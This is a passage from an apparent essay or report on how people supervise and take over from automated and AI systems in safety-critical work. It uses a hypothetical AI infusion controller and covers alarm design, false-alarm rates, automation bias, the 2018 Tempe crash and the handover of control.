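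More recent work shows that the same kind of display can do harm. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer diagnosis in a web-based experiment. High confidence scores increased their trust but made them over-reliant and reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. For the infusion controller, this suggests that the maker should mark the uncertain rates prominently and say little about the rest, because a "98% confident" label on a wrong rate could be worse than no label.

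Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed how well people and AI performed together relative to the better of the two alone. Most of the tasks were not safety-critical.

Research on transparency is more encouraging. A review of experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without a general increase in workload. Some of the difference may arise because these displays often show what an automated system is doing and plans to do, whereas the medical explanations mostly show which inputs a model relied on. A nurse can compare "next rate: 9.0 in three minutes" with the patient's condition,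 but she has nothing to compare with a list of input weights. This interpretation is tentative because the experiments also differ in tasks, participants and measures.

### Why a good explanation can make a wrong output more convincing

If the loose sensor makes the controller double the rate, the screen might display "Brain activity indicates that the patient is waking." This message accurately reflects the controller's calculation but is wrong about the patient. A nurse who saw only the new rate might go to check. If she also sees a plausible clinical reason for it and has two other patients waiting, she might not.

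An explanation of this kind gives only reasons to accept the output. If the nurse cannot check it against something else, it adds no independent evidence, though it may seem to. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made non-specialists more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Doctors may respond in a similar way. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested how 220 physicians used AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw "local" explanations, which marked the relevant area of the image, and others saw "global" ones, which compared the case with examples of the diagnosis. When the advice was right, the physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The second difference is small and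 may be due to chance, but local explanations showed no sign of protecting physicians from bad advice.

Average accuracy can conceal this problem. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rates, 10 are wrong. Explanations raise the share of right rates that nurses accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong rates they accept from 50% to 60%. Their correct decisions rise from 797 to 895, but the number of wrong rates that reach patients also rises, from five to six. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong rate is compared with a needless override.

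Showing the evidence against the output would probably help too, for example "Brain activity up, but no movement and blood pressure falling." *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with 628 people, using explanations that addressed the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably have made. People who saw these explanations became better at making decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary ones, with no loss of accuracy. The experiment did not test professionals in an emergency.

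Another option is to give no explanation. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that users may reasonably take a missing explanation as an honest sign that they have to judge for themselves. That could work for a doctor with ten minutes to spare, but a nurse with three patients may accept the rate without judging it.

*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the operator's passive role, which explanations do not change. It proposes splitting a large AI system into small units that people can understand and direct. In its railway example, "identify the trains affected by this disruption" is a suitable task for one unit because its purpose, inputs and rules are clear, while "select the best rerouting strategy" is too broad. The traffic controller still chooses the strategy. The proposal is attractive,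 but nobody has yet built or tested a system using this method. It also may not suit tasks like sedation, where the AI has to weigh several signals together every five minutes.

### Which signals should be alarms

A display helps only while someone is looking at it, and people are poor at watching for rare events. An alarm is meant to bring the operator back. (Drivers who have to take over from an automated car need alerts with their own timing, and operators with hearing or vision loss need signals in more than one form.)

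ONR distinguishes alarms from two lesser signals, warnings and alerts. A warning indicates that a reading is approaching a set limit or that an action could be hazardous. An alert gives information that requires no action. A signal should be an alarm only if the operator has a defined response to it. On the infusion controller, "blood pressure below limit" is an alarm because the nurse has to check the patient and probably lower the rate. "Rate close to ceiling" is a warning, and "rate lowered to 3.8" is an alert and can be silent.

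ONR warns that modern systems make it so easy to add alarms that their number can exceed what operators can handle. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, for example, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds, in roughly the last eleven minutes before the explosion in July 1994.

The main international standard for industrial alarms is IEC 62682, and the US standard ISA-18.2 is similar. Both require rationalisation, in which a team reviews every proposed alarm and records its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the required response, the time available, the limit that triggers it and its priority. Alarms that fail the review are removed or downgraded to warnings or log entries. If an overdose might set off separate alarms for a high infusion rate, deep sedation and low blood pressure, and the nurse should do the same thing in each case, the team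 could combine them.

Industrial guidance, including EEMUA 191 from an association of equipment users, also gives rough benchmarks for alarms. An operator can generally manage an average of about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, while more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. A common target is for about 80% of alarms to have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because "high" means little if most alarms are marked that way. These are planning figures for control rooms, and a nurse who is also turning patients may well be unable to handle as many alarms.

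For medical devices, IEC 60601-1-8 sets the priority according to how bad the harm could be and how soon it could occur:

| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate onset | Prompt onset | Delayed onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Prompt" means there is usually enough time for a person to correct the problem, and "immediate" means there usually isn't. The highest priority therefore includes cases where an alarm alone may come too late, so the maker also needs to add automatic protection. The standard also specifies different sounds and lights for each priority, such as a flashing red light for high and a flashing yellow one for medium.

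An alarm's priority does not depend on how likely the alarm is to be true, so a sensor that keeps coming loose can produce high-priority alarms all night.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose that 1 five-minute period in 1,000 is hazardous, and that the detector sounds in 95% of hazardous periods and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 periods, 100 are hazardous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the 99,900 safe periods, which is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

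95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

The nurse's three patients have 432 such periods in a shift. She would hear roughly 22 false alarms a night and a real one every two or three nights. She would learn from experience, correctly, that the alarm is nearly always wrong.

If a better detector cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and still catches 95% of hazards, it raises about 500 false alarms in 100,000 periods. About 84% of its alarms are still false, but the nurse now hears only about two false alarms a shift.

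The maker could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, so that the same detector sounds only for more extreme readings. This costs nothing to build, but the detector then misses more hazards. The number it misses depends on how much the readings in safe and hazardous periods overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 0.5% lowers detection from 95% to about 76%.

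| Detector | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Better detector | 95 | 5 | about 500 | 16% |
| Original with a higher threshold | 76 | 24 | about 500 | 13% |

The last two detectors would seem almost the same to the nurse because both give about the same small number of false alarms. But the one with the higher threshold misses nearly five times as many hazards. A manufacturer that advertises a 90% reduction in false alarms should therefore have to report the detection rate too.

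Another option is to sound the alarm only after two hazardous readings in a row. If errors in successive periods are independent, the original detector's false-alarm rate falls to 0.25% (0.05²) and its detection rate to about 90% (0.95²), so about 27% of alarms would be real. However, this delays the alarm by five minutes, during which an overdose continues. Independence is also doubtful, because a sensor that is loose now will probably still be loose in five minutes.

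Real wards have a similar problem. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

The most serious hazards can occur in far fewer than one in 1,000 periods. A dangerous overdose that begins at a bed once in ten years occurs in about one of a million five-minute periods. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the nurses at that bed would hear more than 5,000 false alarms for each real one. No plausible training would keep them treating every alarm as a possible overdose. For a hazard this rare, the fixed ceiling on the dose rate is likely to protect patients better than an alarm.

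## How well do people supervise AI that is usually right?

If no alarm sounds, the nurse has to notice a wrong rate herself. Psychologists were studying this kind of monitoring long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

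Taking over requires skills that the automation gives her no chance to practise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Manual skill declines without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner, at a moment when something has already gone wrong. (How an organisation keeps those skills alive over months is a separate problem.)

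The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel when they take over. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that in a crisis people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly.

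A nurse monitoring the infusion controller can't check its calculations as it makes them, because the hospital bought it to weigh more signals, faster, than she can. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". That seems too strong for the infusion controller, because a nurse can see a patient's blood pressure collapse without following the model's arithmetic, but it is closer to the truth when the infusion rate creeps up by 3% every five minutes.

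### Four ways supervision fails

*Loss of vigilance* is a decline in attention during a long watch in which little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in small, regular steps and report an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance roughly levelled off. People still caught most of the double steps, so the decline was milder than Bainbridge suggested when she cited Mackworth's work for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour.

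*Complacency* means checking the automation too little because it has been reliable. A complacent operator may be alert but busy with another task. In the classic experiment, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave non-pilots three simultaneous flight tasks. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to monitor caught nearly all the failures. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having competing tasks, as a nurse with three patients does.

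*Automation bias* leads people to miss what the automation does not flag and to follow it when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors with students in a simple flight simulation, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the critical events. When an aid failed to flag these events, students responded to 59%, although their gauges showed everything they needed. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

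*Distrust* leads operators to rely on AI too little. After false alarms or obvious mistakes, they may ignore correct outputs or do the work themselves. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

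A hospital that treats all four as "inattention" may choose the wrong remedy. A rest break could restore the nurse's vigilance, but it would not make her doubt a controller that has been right for months.

### Students in laboratories and professionals at work

Many of these participants were students or volunteers with little practice and nothing at stake. Professionals have more skill and stronger reasons to be careful, but good evidence about them is scarcer. Bach and colleagues found that researchers in safety-critical industries most often measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, which do not show how many errors people catch.

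Professionals are susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

General training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received correct advice throughout and scored 85%, while the others received wrong advice in three cases and scored 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training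 may still have helped. In both studies, the advice was wrong far more often than it would be in a good product, which gave participants more reason to suspect it than a nurse would have on the ward.

The evidence for lost vigilance is weaker outside the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a trial of nearly 1.2 million women in English breast screening, where two people read each set of mammograms. In half the batches, the second reader worked in reverse order so that the two would not both be tired for the same cases. This did not increase the number of cancers found, and detection did not decline as readers worked through a batch. But the batches were fairly short, and reading images is more active than watching a pump.

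Air traffic controllers also coped with false alarms better than one might expect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 real alerts of possible collisions and judged 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded because they were already following the traffic. A nurse who relies on an alarm to know where to look does not have the protection of already following the situation.

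Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test mammograms into radiologists' normal work, where very few women have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a set where half the cases had cancer. The study did not involve AI, but a supervisor looking for a reliable system's rare mistakes has a similar task.

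The most encouraging evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women. An AI system sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that this arrangement found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers, with 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that professionals can work well with a fallible AI when the division of work is carefully planned. It does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because it evaluated the arrangement as a whole.

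### Are people and AI better together than apart?

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which found no average benefit from explanations or confidence displays, also examined whether combining people with AI helps. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

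| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. When the task was classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to trust it. If so, an operator's contribution may disappear as the AI improves, even if she remains as competent and careful as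 before.

Results varied widely around this average, and the evidence for an overall loss is weaker in the later experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no clear effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a version of the meta-analysis that updates automatically as new studies appear. Its main result is still that people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

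These results are not enough reason to remove the nurse. Participants included doctors, students and people hired online for small tasks, and most tasks were choices among a few options. The type of participant made no significant difference to the results, but that is weak evidence about nurses supervising a pump. Average accuracy also gives a trivial error and a fatal one the same weight, so a supervisor who slightly lowers it could still be worth having if she prevents the worst outcomes.

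### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

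| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle" and "other", then becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
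| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer; the car is moving at 39 mph |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so she had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. But she was also breaking a clear company rule, so the crash is not a pure example of attention fading despite an operator's best efforts.

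The design relied on the operator's attention more than it needed to. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not predict where the pedestrian was heading. The engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The system did not alert the operator during that second. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system did not use it to reduce the impact.

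Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere and both might send commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

About nineteen minutes before the crash, the driving system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control within three seconds. She could evidently respond to an alert, but in the crash the alert came far too late.

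The company had also removed other protections, including a second crew member. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. From the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the phone rule. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but did not start routine checks. The company had no safety department. The operator had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

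The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. That order is defensible for the final seconds, but the company's decisions matter more for designers of future systems, because the company relied mainly on the operator to brake in an emergency and hardly checked whether the operator was paying attention.

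### Why a tenfold better AI may be only twice as safe

Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the operator catches 90% of the errors, which leaves 0.1% of cases wrong. The maker then releases a version that is wrong in only 0.1% of cases. Because errors are now rarer, the operator catches only 50% of them, which leaves 0.05% of cases wrong. A tenfold reduction in the AI's errors has only halved the errors that get past the operator.

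On the nurse's ward, with 432 adjustments a shift, uncorrected wrong rates would become half as frequent, falling from about one every two or three shifts to one every four or five. But a maker that assumed she would still catch 90% would predict a remaining error rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the actual rate. The catch rates here are invented, but some evidence supports the assumption that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The NTSB cites research in which people detected automation failures less often when the failures were rare, and the mammography experiment also suggests this.

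So far the operator has made no mistakes of her own. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that she catches and corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.

She makes the whole better than the AI alone only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w.

| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Final error rate | Compared with the AI alone |
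|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0% | 0.10% | A tenth of the errors |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0% | 0.05% | Half the errors |
| 1% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.30% | About a third of the errors |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.25% | 2.5 times as many errors |

With the first AI, the nurse can wrongly override almost four correct rates per shift before she does more harm than good, but with the second, only about one every four or five shifts. If the second AI replaced the first, she could go from reducing errors to adding them without changing her habits.

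The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. Cutting a correct rate by a tenth for five minutes may not harm the patient, while leaving a doubled rate in place could be fatal. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless override, the nurse's overrides prevent more harm than they cause in all four rows.

### Which remedies help?

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also put a second person back in the car. The NTSB said these changes began to address the weak oversight, but it had no results showing how much they helped. Uber had also limited its testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

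Such monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe, where the operator was looking down. It helps less when a driver sees the danger but expects the car to deal with it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car failed to react to an obstacle, and 21 of them (28%) still hit it. A camera that tracks the nurse's gaze would be even less useful, since she is supposed to look at her patients rather than the screen.

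**Active tasks.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In a laboratory study that supports this, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned a monitoring task to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and participants then caught more of the automation's failures. The work has to involve the decision itself because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people who keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

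*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a more permanent version for rail control, in which a human controller can propose a new schedule and the AI checks it. This keeps the controller involved and leaves the monitoring to the AI, which is better suited to it. The idea is sensible, but the paper gives no performance data. The arrangement also suits decisions that take minutes better than a dose that changes every five minutes for each of three patients.

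Airports project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage so that screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they missed one. In laboratory searches for rare targets, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts with many targets and full feedback. Inserting test cases is probably the most direct remedy for the rarity of errors, and it also lets the hospital measure the catch rate, which it would otherwise have to guess.

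Inserting deliberate errors to test a nurse carries two risks. A test case could reach a patient, which must never happen, and Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failure makes operators distrust the system. A hospital could reduce both risks by replaying recorded cases on a separate screen and clearly announcing them as exercises, but then the nurse would know when to be alert.

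If the nurse writes down a rate before she sees the controller's, the controller can't influence her first opinion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think with 199 participants recruited online. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked them less.

The result for professionals is less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore raises both c and w, and could make things worse when the AI is very accurate. The method would also take the nurse about as long as approving every rate, so a hospital would have to reserve it for large or unusual changes.

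Mackworth found that half-hour spells with rest in between largely prevented the decline in detection. After the crash in Tempe, Uber limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. That limit may be wise for other reasons, but it would not have saved the pedestrian, because the operator had been on duty in the car for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Fatigue is a more plausible danger for a nurse in the tenth hour of a night shift, but shorter shifts mean more handovers, and at each one somebody may forget to mention a problem.

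### Keeping a supervisor or removing a nominal one

The best argument for keeping a human supervisor is that people can respond to cases nobody planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises treating variation in how people work as a fault that designers should eliminate, and argues that training, procedures and automation depend on that variation to succeed. For example, a nurse who stops the controller because a patient "looks wrong" may be departing from the procedure. Such rescues are hard to count because incidents are seldom investigated when the patient is unharmed, so accident statistics probably understate what supervisors contribute.

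The case for removing a nominal supervisor, one who has the title but no realistic chance of catching an error, resembles Ben Green's objection to oversight rules: her presence can excuse a flawed system. In Tempe, engineers allowed the car to delay braking partly because they expected a person to step in. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that if engineers could not provide one and the costs of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. That still seems right, and it applies however attentive the operator is. (How much warning people need before they take over is a question for the design of the handover.)

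The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about having a person present and the other is about relying on her. A hospital can keep the nurse, whom the patients need anyway, and rely on her in its safety calculation only for errors she has been shown to catch. If the infusion controller is acceptably safe only when she catches 90% of its errors, and a trial on the ward finds that she catches 50%, the hospital needs a fixed limit on the infusion rate, a better model or fewer patients per nurse, because telling her to pay more attention would barely change the risk.

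## How should control pass between the machine and the operator?

A nurse who notices that the infusion controller has doubled a rate still has to take control of the rate, keep control until the problem is over and then return it to the machine. Each of these steps can go wrong. In some accidents, operators lost control even though they had noticed the problem and had a working override.

### Control points

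ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the specification known as TS 8200, supplies a vocabulary for such handovers. A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch, a software function or a subsystem that receives signals. Engagement of control means taking over a set of control points, and disengagement means releasing them. Together they make up a transfer of control. (In ISO/IEC's terms, the nurse is a "controller" and the infusion controller is the system she controls.)

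A transfer of control does not by itself change what the system does. If the nurse takes over at a rate of 8.0 and does not change it, the patient still receives 8.0.

The control points that the operator takes over also matter. TS 8200 uses "span of control" for the subset of control points that serve a specific purpose. Suppose the infusion controller runs one pump with a sedative and another with a drug that raises blood pressure. If the nurse takes over only the sedative, the AI will keep adjusting the other drug in response to her changes, and she may wrongly think she controls both.

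ISO/IEC require a controllable system to show its state to whoever controls it, and to accept and carry out their instructions. A system that cannot receive or execute instructions, perhaps because the network is down, is in an "out of control state". ISO/IEC class both this state and uncertain states as unsafe. On a strict reading, a pump would therefore be unsafe if it left the nurse unsure whether she or the AI was setting the rate, even if the rate was right.

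### Intervention interfaces

An operator often wants something between full manual control and leaving the machine alone. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) proposed designing for this. They define an intervention as a user's action that diverts a running automated system from its predefined behaviour. An intervention interface unobtrusively keeps the user aware of what the automation is doing, suggests ways to intervene and lets the user change the running process with immediate effect.

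Familiar controls can become ambiguous in an autonomous system. Schmidt and Herrmann ask what it should mean when someone in an autonomous car presses the accelerator and then lets go. The person might want the car to slow down or to return to the speed it had set automatically. The designer has to pick one meaning and make it obvious.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions into six levels according to how much planning they demand of the user. The examples here are invented for the infusion controller:

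| Level | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause and resume | The nurse freezes the rate for ten minutes while she turns the patient |
| 2 | Temporary manual control | She sets the rate herself until the patient is back from a scan |
| 3 | Temporary change to data, a threshold or a rule | She tells the controller to ignore a loose sensor until a colleague replaces it |
| 4 | A change made to explore its effects | She asks what the controller would do with a lower sedation target |
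| 5 | A change for a future period | She schedules lighter sedation from 6 to 8 a.m., when a doctor will examine the patient |
| 6 | A change that affects several processes | She staggers two patients' lighter periods so that both do not wake at once |

Level 3 is particularly useful when a sensor comes loose. Pausing the controller would also stop the doubled rate, but the nurse would have to set the rate by hand for the rest of the night. If she can exclude the bad signal, the controller can keep running on the others, provided the maker has tested it without that signal. Herrmann wants interfaces to let users intervene separately in what a system senses, what it decides and what it does.

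Herrmann illustrates level 4 with a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning about the one in use to find out whether the prediction was right. A nurse cannot experiment on a patient like that, so the infusion controller should offer exploration only as a preview or simulation.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of action and did not test them. He knows of no complete intervention interface, only individual functions such as the party mode on a heating system. The taxonomy is therefore most useful as a checklist of functions that a maker may have forgotten.

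### Why a stop button is not enough

European law requires a way to halt a high-risk system. A stop function is worth having, but it has several weaknesses if it is the only way to intervene.

Stopping is all or nothing, so the operator loses everything the system was doing well. Restarting can also be slow and expensive, and Herrmann argues that people therefore avoid the button and let a doubtful process run, or find an unofficial way around it. A nurse who knows that a restart takes fifteen minutes of calibration will probably hesitate before she presses stop for a rate that looks only slightly high. (For some systems, stopping is itself dangerous.)

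People also forget to switch systems back on. Some trucks have an assistant that brakes when the vehicle ahead is too close. When a car joins the motorway just in front of the truck, the assistant may brake even though the driver sees no need. Some drivers therefore switch it off and forget to switch it back on. Schmidt and Herrmann write that this regularly causes accidents, though they give no figures.

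Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. The assistant then switches itself back on and signals that it has done so. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, the maker should treat this as evidence that the assistant needs a permanent change.

### Visible resumption

Automatic resumption solves the truck driver's problem but could leave the nurse with mode confusion. If her override expires while the sensor is still loose, the controller will double the rate again, even though she believes she has dealt with the problem.

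Herrmann argues that everyone affected must be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends. On a hospital ward, that includes both the nurse and the colleague who covers the nurse's break. A message that disappears after five seconds would not be enough, because both of them might be away from the bedside when it appears.

Whether a function should resume by itself depends on what it does. The truck's braking assistant is a backup that acts only in an emergency, so the main danger is that it stays off. The AI that sets the sedative rate performs the main task, so the danger is that it resumes while the operator believes she is in control. It seems sensible to let protective functions resume automatically and to make the others wait for a person. On the infusion pump, the fixed ceiling on the rate would stay on throughout, while the AI would request confirmation before resuming control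 of the rate. If nobody responded, it would keep the operator's rate and signal for attention.

### A time budget for intervention

To prevent harm, the whole sequence from detection to the system's response has to fit into the time that the hazard allows:

detection + alert + perception + decision + action + system response < time until harm.

Suppose a doubled rate would injure a particular patient after eight minutes, or 480 seconds. An invented budget might look like this:

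| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Blood pressure falls far enough for the monitor to recognise a problem | 180 |
| Alert | The monitor repeats the reading and sounds an alarm | 10 |
| Perception | The nurse leaves the other bed and sees which patient and which rate are involved | 45 |
| Decision | She works out that the sedative is the cause | 60 |
| Action | She takes over the rate and lowers it | 15 |
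| System response | The pump slows down and the blood pressure starts to recover | 120 |
| Total | | 430 |

The margin is 50 seconds. If the nurse is turning another patient and cannot leave for 90 seconds, the total rises to 520 seconds and she is too late.

The operator's three steps take only 120 of the 430 seconds. Even if training could halve them, it would save only a minute. Having the controller raise the alarm within ten seconds of doubling a rate, instead of waiting for the blood pressure to fall, would save nearly three minutes. It would also cause more false alarms, since some large increases are correct.

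Makers should base the budget on how long the whole sequence takes in realistic trials, not on the average time for each step. If the averages add up to exactly 480 seconds, the nurse will be late in roughly half of all cases. Adding up near-worst times for every step is too pessimistic, because all six rarely go badly at once.

ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, separates an operator's primary task, such as reading a display and acting on it, from the secondary tasks of getting to the right control. These might include walking across an older control room, and on a computer they include finding the right screen. Designers can easily leave them out of a time budget. If a nurse has to log in and open two menus, the action might take 35 seconds instead of 15, which would use up 20 of her 50 seconds of margin.

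### Ten seconds on the motorway

Some of the most precise rules on handover are for cars. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an automated lane keeping system steers and controls speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is driving, the driver can use the car's screen for other things.

The system must recognise when it will be unable to continue, for example because of roadworks or a missing lane marking. It then issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which slows the car to a stop with the hazard lights on unless the driver takes over first. The system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

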